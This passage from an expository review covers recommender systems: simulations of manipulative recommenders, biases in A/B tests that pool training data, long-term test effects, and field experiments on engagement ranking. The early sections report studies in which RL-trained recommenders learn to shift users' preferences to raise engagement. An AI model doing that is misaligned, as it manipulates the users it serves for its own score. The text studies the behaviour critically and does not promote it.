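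They call the loss of engagement slight, but a fall from 7.49 to 5.28 is almost 30%. Simulated engagement isn't the same as time spent in an app, but a company that launches new versions for gains below 1% is unlikely to consider a loss of that size slight.

Those results assume perfect knowledge of how users change. When Carroll and colleagues used the learned model of users instead, it ranked the recommenders in the right order but overestimated the manipulative one, the planning recommender with no penalty. Judged by the preferences users would have had under random recommendations, the model estimated the value of that recommender's items at 2.05, when the true value was −1.09. A company comparing several candidates would still have picked the safer one, but it would have approved the manipulative recommender if it had tested that one alone and required only a score above zero.

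### Influence that the authors built in

In all three simulations of learned influence, recommendations can change users because the researchers designed the simulated users that way. Krueger and colleagues emphasise that they built drift into their news service. Kasirzadeh and Evans wrote the polarisation rule themselves, and Carroll and colleagues say that they chose a set-up in which the incentive to manipulate would lead a system trained by reinforcement learning to do so. These experiments can show that systems trained with common methods will learn to influence people if a way exists and improves the system's score, but they are not evidence that real people can be influenced in that way or to that degree.

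The simulations differ even on the direction of the effect. In Krueger and colleagues' news service, seeing a topic always makes a reader more interested in it, but in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, seeing posts from the opposing side makes a partisan keener on their own side. The three-phase strategy would backfire with the news service's readers, because right-wing posts would increase a left-wing reader's interest in right-wing posts.

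Real data could settle such questions, but the studies use it only in part. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* takes its users' starting histories, daily activity and willingness to try new things from real records, but the researchers set the adoption rate, which determines how strongly recommendations affect behaviour. Carroll and colleagues' method goes further in principle, because it uses ordinary logs to learn how preferences change. They tested it only on logs from simulated users, because real logs do not contain the true preferences needed to check its estimates.

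A company could at least check whether the model predicts people's choices under a recommender it has not seen, but accurate predictions would not prove that the inferred preferences were right. Someone may click on more political posts because their interests have changed or because the service has stopped offering much else, and the method relies on an assumed formula for choice to distinguish the two. In the simulations, a wrong formula made the predictions worse, so poor predictions would give engineers some warning that the formula was wrong. Carroll and colleagues also expect the method to need much more data, and more varied data, for real users than for simulated ones, because real users' preferences depend on their beliefs about the world as well as on what a service offers.

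## A/B tests whose participants also train the model

Companies test candidate recommenders on live users largely because logged data can't reliably show which one is best. *Deep learning for recommender systems* (Steck, Baltrunas and colleagues, 2021) describes this problem at Netflix. When the company's engineers first tried deep learning, some of the new models did far better than older ones on held-back viewing records. In live A/B tests, the gains sometimes disappeared, and in rare cases the new model did worse than the old one.

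The engineers attribute this partly to the use of proxies. Netflix wants lasting satisfaction, which is hard to measure, so it trains models on short-term behaviour such as clicks and plays. A simple model trained on a proxy may still do roughly what the company wants. A more powerful one fits the proxy more closely, and can reach a point where more plays no longer mean more satisfaction.

Chen, Chung and colleagues point out in *Common pitfalls in training and evaluating recommender systems* that people can't click on a product the shop never showed them, so a new model scores well on a log of past clicks by recommending what the old one recommended. They simulated a shop with 1,000 products, where each product page linked to five others chosen at random. A simple model that recommends whatever people viewed next learned the layout of the pages when trained on the full log, and put all five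 linked products in its top ten. When it learned only from clicks that no link or recommendation had prompted, it included about 1% of the linked products.

Jadidinejad, Macdonald and Ounis (2020), in *Using Exploration to Alleviate Closed Loop Effects in Recommender Systems*, measured the effect using real clicks on news articles that Yahoo's front page had shown at random. To imitate the log that a deployed model would have collected, they kept only the records where the model's choice matched the random one. They then scored two ranking methods from 0 to 1 on how near the top each placed the articles people clicked. On the random data the methods scored 0.22 and 0.24. On the log that the first method would have collected, they scored 0.85 and 0.84. The rise from about 0.2 to over 0.8 exceeds the margin of error. The order of the two methods also changed, but the differences between them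 are well within that margin. Clicks are much easier to predict in a log of one model's choices, so a test on that log overstates the performance of any model trained on it.

Live tests avoid this problem because each version chooses its own items, but they don't help engineers decide what to test. Rohde (2024), in *Why the Shooting in the Dark Method Dominates Recommender Systems Practice*, complains that engineers build each candidate to improve some proxy and have no principled way to tell offline whether that proxy is better than the last one.

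### What each version learns from the other

An A/B test is supposed to predict what would happen if the company gave everyone the new version. Comparing the two groups predicts this reliably only if one group's treatment doesn't affect the other group. Drug trials usually meet this condition, since one patient's pill doesn't affect a patient taking the placebo. Tests of recommenders often violate it, because companies commonly train both versions on a single log of both groups' behavior.

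Suppose the new version explores more and shows the bicycle-repair lesson to some cyclists in its group, who watch it to the end. The old version, retrained on the same log, then starts recommending the lesson to cyclists in the other group. It now performs better than it would have alone, so the test understates the value of exploring.

Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, call the resulting error symbiosis bias. In their model, the outcome for user $i$, such as how much the user watches, is

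$$Y_i = \beta_{z_i} + M\,\delta_{z_i} + \sum_{j} \gamma_{z_i z_j}\, w_{ij}$$

Here $z_i$ is 1 if user $i$ has the new version and 0 if they have the old one, $z_j$ is the same for user $j$, and the sum runs over all users $j$. $\beta_{z_i}$ is the basic performance of user $i$'s version. $M$ is the number of items in the catalogue, and $\delta_{z_i}$ is how much that version gains from each extra item. The weight $w_{ij}$ is how much user $j$'s behaviour informs the recommendations for user $i$, and it is large if they have similar tastes. $\gamma_{z_i z_j}$ is how much user $i$'s version gains from the data of someone on user $j$'s version, so $\gamma_{10}$ is what the new version gains from the data of the old version's users.

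If the two versions have the same $\beta$ and $\delta$, and each user's weights add up to 1, the gains from data are as follows.

| | From the new version's users | From the old version's users |
|---|---|---|
| New version | 4 | 3 |
| Old version | 2 | 1 |

If everyone had the new version, all its data would come from its own users and it would gain 4. If everyone had the old version, it would gain 1, so a full switch would add 4 − 1 = 3. In a test with equal groups and evenly pooled data, the new version gains the average of 4 and 3, which is 3.5, and the old version gains the average of 2 and 1, which is 1.5. The test therefore shows a difference of 2, a third less than the effect of a full switch.

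A small test group wouldn't help here. With 10% of users on the new version, the new version gains 3.1 and the old one gains 1.1, so the difference is still 2. The old version is close to its normal performance, but the new one learns almost entirely from users who never saw its choices. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026), a field experiment on a platform that pools its training data, gives its 10% treatment share as one reason to expect little interference. That is reasonable for the control group, but less reassuring about what the treated group would do after a full launch. The paper acknowledges that any remaining interference probably made its measured effect too small.

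### When the worse version wins

*Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2025) proves that the test can also pick the worse version, a more serious error than an underestimate. The paper compares algorithms by regret, the total reward lost by not always showing the best item. A greedy algorithm, which always shows whatever has done best so far, can get stuck on a poor item, so its expected regret grows in proportion to time when it runs alone. When it shares data with an algorithm that explores, its regret stops growing, because the other algorithm finds the good items and takes the losses from failed attempts. The test then ranks the greedy algorithm above the one that explores.

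The same thing can happen in the model by Brennan and colleagues. Suppose exploring lowers the new version's score by 1 point per user. Training only on data from the new version's users adds 4 points to either version's score, while training only on data from the old version's users adds 1. Alone, the new version scores 4 − 1 = 3 and the old one scores 1. In an evenly split test, both gain 2.5 from the pooled log, but the new version still loses 1 point for exploring, so the old version wins by 2.5 to 1.5. If the company drops the new version because of this result, the score for every user ends up at 1.

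If the worse algorithm does badly because it explores too much, the test still ranks the two algorithms correctly. Li and colleagues also describe a warning sign that companies could check for with little extra work, since they often increase the share of users in a test in stages. In the example, the average over all users is 2.8 when 10% have the old version, 2.0 at 50% and 1.2 at 90%. The old version scores higher at every stage, but the whole service gets worse as more people receive it. If a version appears to win but shows this pattern, it is probably benefiting from data generated by its rival.

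A version trained on pooled data can also learn something false. Suppose the new version takes account of the time of day and shows long films in the evening. The old version, which ignores the time, learns from the pooled log that people often finish long films, and starts recommending them in the morning too. Statisticians call such a hidden common cause *confounding*. In a simulation in *Confounding is a Pervasive Problem in Real World Recommender Systems* (2025), the error lasted as long as the test did. Training each version on its own log removed the error but left each version with a smaller sample.

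### Evidence from a country-level test

Brennan and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, looked for symbiosis bias in a 25% test on a recommender with millions of users. The test assigned whole countries to one version or the other, and the new version boosted recently published content. If data leaked between versions, people in control countries should also have started watching more recent content, especially where tastes overlapped with those of treated countries.

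Consumption of recent content rose more in control countries whose viewing had overlapped more with that of treated countries before the test. Among treated countries, overlap made almost no difference.

Countries with overlapping tastes often share a language and follow the same news, so some of the rise could have spread through people rather than the model. The flat result in treated countries is some evidence against this, since a shared trend would probably have affected them too. But the analysis compares countries before and during the test, and Brennan and colleagues concede that it isn't rigorous causal evidence. They also don't report how much the leak distorted the test's overall result. So the bias very likely exists in practice, but its usual size on a live service is unknown.

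### Separating data, users or items

One remedy is to train each version only on its own users' data, but each model then learns from half as much, which introduces another error. Brennan and colleagues assume that half the data brings half the gain. In the first example, the new version would then gain 2 and the old one 0.5, so the test would show a difference of 1.5, which is further from the true 3 than the pooled test's result. This assumption is pessimistic, because each addition of data usually helps less than the last. If half the data brought 90% of the gain, the test would show 2.7. The problem is worse for a company that puts only a few percent of users in the new group, since the new model gets only that share of the data. The company can instead compare two small groups of equal size and leave out everyone else, but both models then have little data to learn from.

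Clustering keeps the pooled log and assigns groups of similar users, such as countries, to the same version. Most of the data that matter to a user then come from people on the same version. If only 20% of the relevant data come from other clusters, the test in the example shows 2.8. Clustering makes the result less precise, because a hundred clusters carry far less statistical information than a hundred million separately assigned users. In practice, users are also still affected by data from other clusters, as the country-level test showed.

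A company can also split users and items together, so that each half of the users sees only its own half of the catalogue. This prevents more kinds of data leakage between versions, but leaves each version with half the data and half the items. The result is misleading if one version depends more on a large catalogue than the other. To predict performance on the full service, the company has to make an assumption about how results grow with the size of the catalogue.

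Brennan and colleagues compared the three designs in a simulation with 100 users and 1,000 items, testing four algorithms in pairs. In the worst cases, pooled data inflated an algorithm's measured take-up nearly tenfold. All three designs reduced this error. In the main setting, splitting users and items together worked best and clustering worked least well, although clustering didn't cause an opposite error from too little data. The order of the designs changed with how strongly simulated users favoured highly ranked items, so it is weak evidence for which design a real company should choose.

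Switching the whole service back and forth between versions would keep them from sharing training data at the same time. But someone may see a product under one version and buy it under the other, and week-to-week changes in demand can also distort the comparison.

### Weighted training

Si (2024), in *Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests*, proposes to keep all the data and change how much each record counts. An extra model learns to estimate, from the features $X$ of a user and an item, the probability $e(X)$ that a record came from the new version's group. If $p$ is the share of users in that group, the weights are

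$$W_{\text{new}} = \frac{e(X)}{p} \qquad\qquad W_{\text{old}} = \frac{1-e(X)}{1-p}$$

Suppose the two groups are the same size and each has watched 100 videos. The new version showed 70 long videos and 30 short ones, and the old version showed 30 long and 70 short, so the pooled log has 100 of each. The new group makes up half the users but watched 70% of the long videos, so each long video gets a weight of 0.7/0.5 = 1.4 when the new version trains. Each short video gets 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. The weighted totals are 140 long and 60 short, the same 70-to-30 mix that the new version would produce by itself. If the two versions chose alike, every weight would be 1 and both could learn from the full log. If one version explores, a record that only it would have produced gets a weight near zero in the other version's training, which keeps the other version from benefiting from that exploration.

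Si tested this on a simulated video service that ranks by predicted viewing time plus a multiple of the predicted chance of finishing. The new version lowered that multiple from 10 to 9. Si ran the test 100 times, each with 1.28 million users split into equal groups. He also ran 100 tests of two identical versions, of which about 5% should show a "significant" difference by chance.

| Training during the test | Average error in viewing time | Spread between tests | False alarms, viewing time | False alarms, share of short videos |
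|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled data | −0.059 | 0.009 | 7% | 4% |
| No retraining | −0.047 | 0.008 | 6% | 6% |
| Separate data | 0.008 | 0.042 | 65% | 94% |
| Weighted data | −0.005 | 0.012 | 9% | 45% |

Weighting removed over 90% of the pooled test's average error, although the extra model was barely better than chance at telling which group a record came from. Training on separate data also removed most of the error, but made individual tests unreliable. Two identical models that learn from different users drift apart by chance, and each model's drift affects everyone in its group. The standard formula for a test's uncertainty misses this shared effect because it treats users as independent, so tests that use it show differences between identical versions most of the time. Weighted training has the same problem to a lesser degree, but its 45% false alarm rate on one measure would still be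 unacceptable in practice. It also requires the company to train two full models and the extra model for every test. Si leaves both the false alarms and the added training to future work.

Filtering the log is a cruder alternative. Oh, Youn and colleagues (2026), in *BAFF*, tried it at Dable, an advertising company in Seoul. Before training one version, they discard records from the other if the two would have ranked the chosen ad very differently or if the other version had bid much more for the slot. To get a benchmark for their live test, they first gave the new model all of one advertiser's traffic on one ad exchange for two days, so that it trained only on its own data. This reference model paid 19.6 per click in local currency, compared with 9.7 for training on pooled data, 10.7 for separate data and 20.0 for the best filter. These results are encouraging but not conclusive, because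 the comparison lasted three days and the 95% interval for the reference model ran from 13 to 32.

### What a two-week test misses

Even with clean data, a test misses effects that appear after it ends. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports what 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities said at a one-day workshop. Tests typically last between three days and three months, and most last two weeks or less. Platforms care about results over a quarter or a year, but those with more than 10 million monthly users run at least 10,000 tests annually and can't keep them all going that long.

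The best-known study of slow effects concerns ad load, meaning how many ads a service shows. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang of Google published it in 2015 as *Focusing on the Long-Term*. They measured how search users gradually learn to ignore ads, which they called ad blindness, or to pay them more attention. According to Sigerson and colleagues, the learned effect followed a simple exponential curve, steep at first and then level, and on mobile phones it was still growing after many weeks. Such a curve can be written as

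$$L(t) = L_\infty\left(1 - 2^{-t/h}\right)$$

where $L(t)$ is the effect after $t$ days, $L_\infty$ is its final size and $h$ is the half-life, the time it takes to reach half of that.

Suppose that extra ads raise revenue by 5% at once, but ad blindness eventually takes away 6%, with a half-life of 30 days. After two weeks, only 28% of that loss has appeared, about 1.7 points, so the test shows a 3.3% gain even though the lasting result is a 1% loss. The half-life comes from ranking, where workshop participants estimated around a month for effects on the number of daily users of social media. At that rate, a one-week test would capture about 15% of the final effect.

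Newer cases also show effects changing over time. Pandora, an internet radio service, varied its ad load for 21 months and found that effects after a year could be more than double those at two months. Sigerson and colleagues collected other cases in which the effect changed direction.

| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook sends only relevant notifications | Time spent fell | Time spent was higher after a year |
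| Facebook ranks with fewer quality signals | Most activity measures rose in the first month | Activity was lower after two years |
| YouTube demotes "trashy" or tabloid-style videos | Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time was up after three months |

Most participants nevertheless thought such reversals were rare, and suspected that researchers publish them more often because they are interesting. There is decent evidence that they are rare. In 200 tests at Netflix, the decision at two weeks matched the decision at two months 95% of the time, and Microsoft reported in 2012 that it couldn't find a single test with significant results in both directions.

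Reversals are rare across all tests, but a platform running 10,000 tests a year with Netflix's 5% disagreement would still make 500 decisions that two more months might have changed. Two months would also have been too short to catch the reversal that Facebook saw after two years. Participants agreed that reversals are more common for certain kinds of change, including changes to content quality, where critics of engagement ranking expect the harm.

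### Holdouts and surrogates

A long-term holdout is a randomly chosen group of users who stay on the old version for months or years after everyone else has switched to the new one. It measures slow effects directly, but the company has to maintain old software and withhold what may be a better service from the group, which raises a separate question of consent. Companies therefore tend to reserve holdouts for their most important changes. Many holdouts also measure the combined effect of everything the company launches in the meantime, so they can show that a year's work raised engagement but not which change raised it.

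If the old version keeps retraining on the pooled log, it learns more every month from people who use the new one, so the holdout gradually stops representing what would have happened without the change. If the company freezes the old version, it gets out of date, and if the company trains it only on the holdout's own data, it has too little to learn from. Either choice makes the new version look better than it is. A longer test therefore reduces the error from slow effects but gives symbiosis bias more time to build up.

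Most companies predict the long-run effect instead. The simplest surrogate is the short-run effect on the same measure, perhaps multiplied by a conversion factor, and participants said that more elaborate methods often do no better. A surrogate index is a prediction $f(S)$ of the long-run outcome from several early signals $S$. Analysts fit $f$ to past data, then compare the average prediction in the two groups.

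*Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) sets out two assumptions behind the index. *Surrogacy* means that, given the early signals, knowing which version a person had would not improve the prediction. *Comparability* means that early signals and later outcomes are related in the same way in the new test as in the past data.

Suppose past users who opened an app on one extra day in their first week were 2 percentage points more likely to be using it six months later. If a new version adds half a day, the index predicts a gain of 1 point. That prediction can be wrong because people with more free time both open apps more and keep them longer, and the new version doesn't give anyone more free time. Or the new version may get its extra visits by sending a notification every seventh day, so that visits no longer predict retention as they did before. A workshop participant gave this second case as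 an example of metric gaming. It is reward hacking by a product team, with the surrogate as the reward. Even without these problems, a permanent change to ranking makes surrogacy less plausible, because it keeps affecting people after the early signals are measured.

Past experiments are a better basis than past behaviour for predicting late effects from early ones, but they can also mislead. If one group happens to include more heavy users, it will score higher on both the early and the late measure. Analysts who compare effects across many small tests will then find that early gains predict late ones, even if they shuffle users between groups at random to remove any treatment effect. Larger tests reduce the problem, as does splitting each test's users at random and measuring the early effect in one half and the late effect in the other. Both approaches require a stock of long experiments,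 which few companies have.

### The right answer about engagement

The statistical remedies described so far help a test estimate engagement accurately, but they don't help when engagement is the wrong thing to measure. In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, content that is harder to stop consuming can lengthen sessions while leaving users worse off. Even if a company isolated the data, clustered the users and ran the test for two years, it would measure the longer sessions correctly without detecting the harm.

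When unhappy users leave, the results of a longer test come closer to reflecting whether users are satisfied. The changes at YouTube and Facebook looked harmful for a few weeks and then proved beneficial, so waiting favoured better content without anyone having to measure satisfaction. Netflix also has reason to look ahead, because its members pay monthly and can cancel. But the workshop's standard problem was to predict the number of daily users six months after a ranking change. Even a perfect surrogate for that number would only show how many people come back, and people return to things they would like to give up. A longer test may therefore favour a change that builds a habit users regret, an effect that a two-week test would have missed.

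## Field experiments and audits of engagement ranking

Researchers outside the ranking teams can rarely change a platform's model, but they can ask users questions that the company's trials leave out, such as whether they liked what they saw or wish they had spent less time on the platform. Some researchers have persuaded a platform to turn off ranking for some of its users. Others have paid people to change their settings, altered feeds inside the web browser, or given people a way to limit their own use.

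### Switching the ranking off

Meta let academics run the best-known test of this kind during the 2020 US election. Andrew Guess and colleagues reported it in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023). The test included more than 20,000 users on Facebook and more than 20,000 on Instagram. For three months, a randomly chosen group saw the newest posts first, while the others kept the usual ranked feed.

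Switching ranking off cut time spent by about 21% on Facebook and 11% on Instagram. Kuaishou counted a 0.467% rise in app stay time as a success for its OneRec-V2 model. The platforms differ, but switching ranking off evidently reduces time spent far more than one model update usually increases it.

Whether users lost anything is less clear. They may have left sooner because the feed had become less interesting, as a defender of ranking would say, or because it had become easier to stop reading. Both are possible in the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, where a user's reflective self wants only part of a session and the impulsive self prolongs it. The effect on the quality of posts was mixed. On Facebook, uncivil posts became rarer, but the share of content from untrustworthy sources rose by 1.9 percentage points from 2.6%. The surveys found no significant effect on political polarisation,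 with a margin of error of about 0.03 standard deviations.

The experiment changed participants' feeds but not their friends' feeds, and the friends presumably kept writing posts that did well under ranking. Meta also kept adjusting its ranked feed around the election. Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues objected in a 2024 letter to *Science* that the control group therefore didn't have the feed people get at other times.

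In *Hate in the Time of Algorithms*, Kalra (2025) compared ranked posts with random ones. Kalra ran the experiment with the platform's cooperation, and it covered 8 million users of an Indian app similar to TikTok. A random feed removes more personalisation than a chronological one, which still reflects whom a person has chosen to follow.

Users on the random feed saw 27% fewer "toxic" posts. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* attributes most of this fall to people with a greater interest in such posts, who used the app less and so viewed fewer posts overall. When these people did see a toxic post, they engaged with it more than before.

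The random feed therefore reduced exposure largely by putting off the people who wanted this content, and they still wanted it. That is some evidence against the idea that ranking creates the demand from one day to the next. Ranking could still have created the demand earlier, because a taste developed on a ranked feed could easily outlast a change of feed.

### Switching it on

Both of those experiments removed ranking. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) also tested adding it. In the summer of 2023, X users could choose between an algorithmic and a chronological feed. The researchers recruited active US users through the polling firm YouGov, randomly assigned each person to one of the feeds for about seven weeks, and paid them to stay on it. Of the 4,965 people who finished, 1,206 had been using the chronological feed before the experiment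 and 3,759 the algorithmic one.

The table compares people who switched with people who started on the same feed and stayed there. Effects in standard deviations (s.d.) are relative to the usual spread between people.

| Outcome | Ranking switched on | Ranking switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement index | +0.14 s.d. | −0.06 s.d. (not significant) |
| Uses X at least as much as before | +5.2 points | −1.6 points (not significant) |
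| Low well-being | +0.03 s.d. (not significant) | +0.01 s.d. (not significant) |
| Follows any conservative account | +3.7 points | +0.2 points (not significant) |

The ranked feed increased engagement among people who were new to it, and the survey detected no change in their happiness. Switching the feed off appeared to affect engagement less, but the difference may be due to chance. Based on the published intervals, the two effects differ in size by about 0.08 standard deviations, with a margin of error of about 0.13.

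The engagement figures come from participants' own reports of how they used X. About 85% of participants said they had mostly or always kept to their assigned feed. Those who had chosen the chronological feed before the experiment may also differ from other users. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for age, education and other recorded traits, but they acknowledge that an unrecorded trait, such as a desire for control, could explain part of the asymmetry.

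Turning on engagement ranking shifted users' opinions about policy and current events by 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, but turning it off did not shift them back. Neither change affected partisanship or polarisation.

The most useful result on feedback is that people who had spent seven weeks on the ranked feed followed more conservative activists, whose posts then appeared in their chronological feeds too. These chronological feeds contained about 60% more posts by conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never left the chronological setting.

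A chronological feed is a poor stand-in for a world without ranking because it shows posts from accounts that people may have found through years of ranked recommendations. Meta's experiment had the same problem. Switching ranking off measures only what it adds today, excluding any changes it has already made to people's lists of friends and accounts, so the result could understate its total influence.

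### Which posts the ranking picks

Auditors can compare what a feed shows with a baseline without changing anyone's feed. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023; published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2025), Smitha Milli and co-workers audited Twitter's ranking in February 2023. For each of about 800 users, they collected the top posts from Twitter's engagement-ranked feed and from a chronological feed of the accounts the user followed, then asked the user about those posts.

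Milli and colleagues found that, on average, users slightly preferred the posts that engagement ranking had picked. Critics of engagement ranking seldom mention this result, which fits the ordinary view that people engage with what they like. But the preference did not extend to political posts. After reading posts from the engagement feed, people also tended to feel better about their own political side and worse about the other.

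Both results make sense if predicted engagement is a decent proxy for what people like on most subjects and a bad one on a few. Someone who replies to a recipe probably liked it, while someone who replies to a politician may be furious. A model that scores posts by the chance of a reply treats the two replies alike. Engagement ranking can then do better on average across all posts even though it picks badly in one area.

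The audit also compared how often each account appeared among the first ten posts in the engagement and chronological feeds. Elon Musk's posts appeared 1,236 more times in the engagement feeds, and no other account gained more than 144. A gap that wide may reflect more than predicted engagement, but auditors can't distinguish a popular account from one that the company has chosen to promote. News organisations lost the most appearances, led by Reuters (−518) and the *New York Times* (−394).

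Gauthier and colleagues found a similar pattern on the same platform a few months later. Posts by news organisations appeared 58% less often in the ranked feed than in the chronological one, and posts by entertainment accounts appeared 21% more often. Posts in the ranked feed averaged 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed. Part of that gap results from the ranking itself, because a post that the algorithm shows to millions of people has more chances to collect likes.

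Milli and colleagues measured reactions immediately after each post, so their audit can't show whether the feelings lasted. They also point out that experiments like Meta's miss effects on what people post. If angry posts do well, people may write more of them, and more will then appear in every feed, including the chronological feeds that researchers use for comparison.

*TikTok and the Art of Personalization* (Vombatkere, Mousavi and Zannettou, 2024) examined how far a feed relies on information the system already has about a person. The study used viewing histories donated by TikTok users. It labelled a video as exploitation if it appeared to follow from interests the user had already shown, and as exploration otherwise. Between a third and a half of the first thousand videos counted as exploitation.

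Some videos will match a person's interests by chance, so Vombatkere and colleagues compared the real histories with those of automated accounts and with randomised ones. For example, if 40% of someone's real feed matched their earlier interests and 15% of a shuffled feed did too, personalisation would account for about 25 of the 40 percentage points.

A feed that is half exploration should give the next model plenty of evidence about items outside a user's known interests, so the bicycle-repair lesson has a better chance than the simple example suggested. But the labels come from outside the system, so a video labelled as exploration may be there because similar users liked it, because it is popular everywhere, or because the model guessed wrong. The study measured personalisation but did not test whether retraining narrows feeds over time.

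### Hiding toxic posts

An audit can compare the posts in two feeds, but measuring how much time a particular kind of post adds to people's use of a site requires an experiment. Researchers can run one without the platform's help by asking people to install a browser extension. *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (2024), a guide to the method, describes how such an extension captures the posts as the site delivers them, reorders or edits them, and puts the result on the page. The extension has to work fast because a slow page could itself change people's behaviour.

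Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez Durán and colleagues (2022), in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, used this method to test whether a platform gains attention from rude, disrespectful or hostile posts. For six weeks, their extension hid toxic posts from randomly chosen users of Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. The experiment had 742 participants, according to ProMarket's *How toxic content drives user engagement on social media* (2025), by one of the researchers.

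People who saw less toxicity spent less time on the three platforms, viewed less content and saw fewer advertisements. Their own posts also became less toxic. They moved some of their time to platforms that the extension didn't alter, so if only one company makes its feed less toxic, it may lose some of its users' time to rivals.

In an early draft, the researchers reported that their system classed 6.6% of the displayed content as toxic. Hiding that content would by itself have reduced the amount people viewed by 6.6% if they had scrolled as far as before and nothing had replaced the hidden posts. Only a larger drop would show that people had lost interest in the rest of the feed.

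The delay that the extension causes might also put people off. In January 2026 the researchers registered a further experiment, *Perception of browser extension*, to check this by varying how long posts stay hidden while the page loads. They expected no effect, based on a pilot, but committed to adjusting the original findings if they found one.

The reason toxic posts hold attention determines whether the result reveals a conflict between holding attention and serving users. In a separate survey experiment, toxicity made people curious. Curiosity can lead people to read an argument they would rather have skipped, but people also enjoy satisfying their curiosity. An earlier abstract of the paper cited the survey as evidence that engagement and welfare "are not necessarily aligned". The May 2026 version omits that claim and concludes only that platforms face a trade-off between curbing toxicity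 and increasing engagement. There is good experimental evidence for this trade-off, but showing harm to the people who stay longer would require a direct measure of whether they were worse off.

The method can also isolate the effects of particular kinds of post, which cancel out when ranking is switched off altogether. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, used a language model to find posts on X that expressed antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity, and moved them within the feeds of 1,256 people for ten days. This changed how people felt about the other party, whereas the broader changes at Meta and on X did not. An experiment can therefore find no effect of ranking as a whole even when one kind of post that ranking promotes does have an effect.

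### How much use people would rather avoid

Unwanted phone use could be measured more directly by how much time people would cut if they could decide in advance how long to spend on their phones and stick to it. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) tried to estimate this in *Digital Addiction*. In 2020 they recruited about 2,000 American adults through Facebook and Instagram advertisements. An app on the participants' Android phones recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

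Economists define addiction by habit formation, where using something today makes a person want it more tomorrow, and a self-control problem, where a person uses more than they would have chosen in advance. Allcott and colleagues randomised a separate treatment for each.

To measure habit formation, researchers paid some participants $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. It was still 19 minutes a day lower than in the control group in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 minutes lower in the three weeks after that.

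Some participants could set daily time limits for each app, which was a way to measure self-control problems. Setting limits was optional and unpaid, but 78% set limits that constrained their use and kept them to the end. Use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. On average, participants were willing to give up $4.20 for three more weeks with the feature. People who were happy with their use would have little reason to pay to restrict it.

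From these results, Allcott and colleagues estimated that self-control problems cause 48 minutes of use a day, or 31%. This is more than twice the effect of the limits because using less now also weakens the habit. A simplified calculation shows how the gap arises. Let $r_t$ be the reduction in daily minutes during three-week period $t$, $d_t$ the part that the treatment causes directly, and $h_t$ the amount by which earlier reductions have weakened the habit:

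$$r_t = d_t + k\,h_t \qquad\qquad h_{t+1} = \rho\,(h_t + r_t)$$

Here $k$ is how strongly the habit affects use, and $\rho$ is how much carries over to the next period. The sequence of 56, 19 and 12 minutes gives $k\rho = 19/56 \approx 0.34$ and $\rho(1+k) = 12/19 \approx 0.63$, so $\rho$ is about 0.29. If a limit directly removes $d = 22$ minutes forever, the reduction settles at

$$r = \frac{d}{1 - \dfrac{k\rho}{1-\rho}} \approx \frac{22}{1 - 0.48} \approx 42$$

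The full model, which also accounts for people's forecasts of their own behaviour, gives 48 minutes. More than half of that comes from projecting the habit forward, and the projection is sensitive to small differences in the data. If the last reading had been 10 or 14 minutes instead of 12, the simplified version would have given 38 or 50. Allcott and colleagues say that the result depends on assumptions such as steady decay of the habit, but that most alternative assumptions would make the estimate larger. They also say it was conservative to assume that the limits removed self-control problems completely.

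A more basic objection is that people may accept a restriction because they think the experimenter wants them to, or because they choose carelessly. Carrera and co-workers found that both sometimes happen when people sign up for exercise commitments. Allcott and colleagues reply that their participants kept setting limits for 12 weeks instead of accepting an unfamiliar contract once. They add that people who used the limits more also reported more trouble with self-control, and that a second method, based on how participants valued the payments for cutting use, implied even larger self-control problems. These replies answer the objection about carelessness well, but they are weaker against the possibility that participants wanted to please the experimenters, because the surveys guided participants through setting limits in line with the use they had called ideal.

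The sample may also be unrepresentative, because it consists of people who responded to an advertisement and let researchers monitor their phones. When Allcott and colleagues reweighted the sample to resemble US adults, the estimate rose, but reweighting by age or income can't correct for any unusual interest participants had in their own phone use. The experiment also began early in the pandemic, when screen time was high.

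People vary widely around this average. *Digital addiction* (2026), a policy brief by the same economists, reports that self-control problems account for less than 10 minutes of use a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. About 42% said they did not want to change how much they used their phones, and most felt that their phones made their lives better.

Cutting back also did little for people's mood. Participants who received payments scored 0.09 standard deviations higher on an index of well-being, mostly because they could concentrate better. Their happiness, anxiety and depression did not change significantly, and the time limits had no significant effect on the index. Allcott and colleagues' figures suggest that people can overuse a service and still gain a great deal from it. Overuse costs American users a total of $20.3 billion a year by their estimate, while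 estimates they cite value the benefits of a single platform to its users at $50 billion to over $300 billion.

None of this shows that the 48 minutes are due to ranking. The experiment limited time in whole apps, including web browsers, and a person can spend an evening in a group chat or on a news site. A small field experiment by Holzer and co-workers, with 138 Facebook users, tested the feed more directly. Reducing the newsfeed to a minimum cut time on Facebook by 64%. The cut was 39% when users could manage the content of the reduced feed themselves, so people seem to have wanted part of the feed back. But this experiment removed the posts along with the ranking, so it can't separate the appeal of friends' news from the effect of the order in which it appears.

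### A retrained model against a frozen one

Some of the experiments compared a ranked feed with an unranked one, and the others altered posts or limited use. None compared a model that keeps learning from its users with a copy that has stopped learning. A ranked feed might hold attention just as well if its model had last learned from users a year ago, in which case continual retraining would have little to do with the 21% fall on Facebook.

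A company could find out by copying its current ranking model and assigning users at random to one of three versions:

| Version | What its model learns from during the test |
|---|---|
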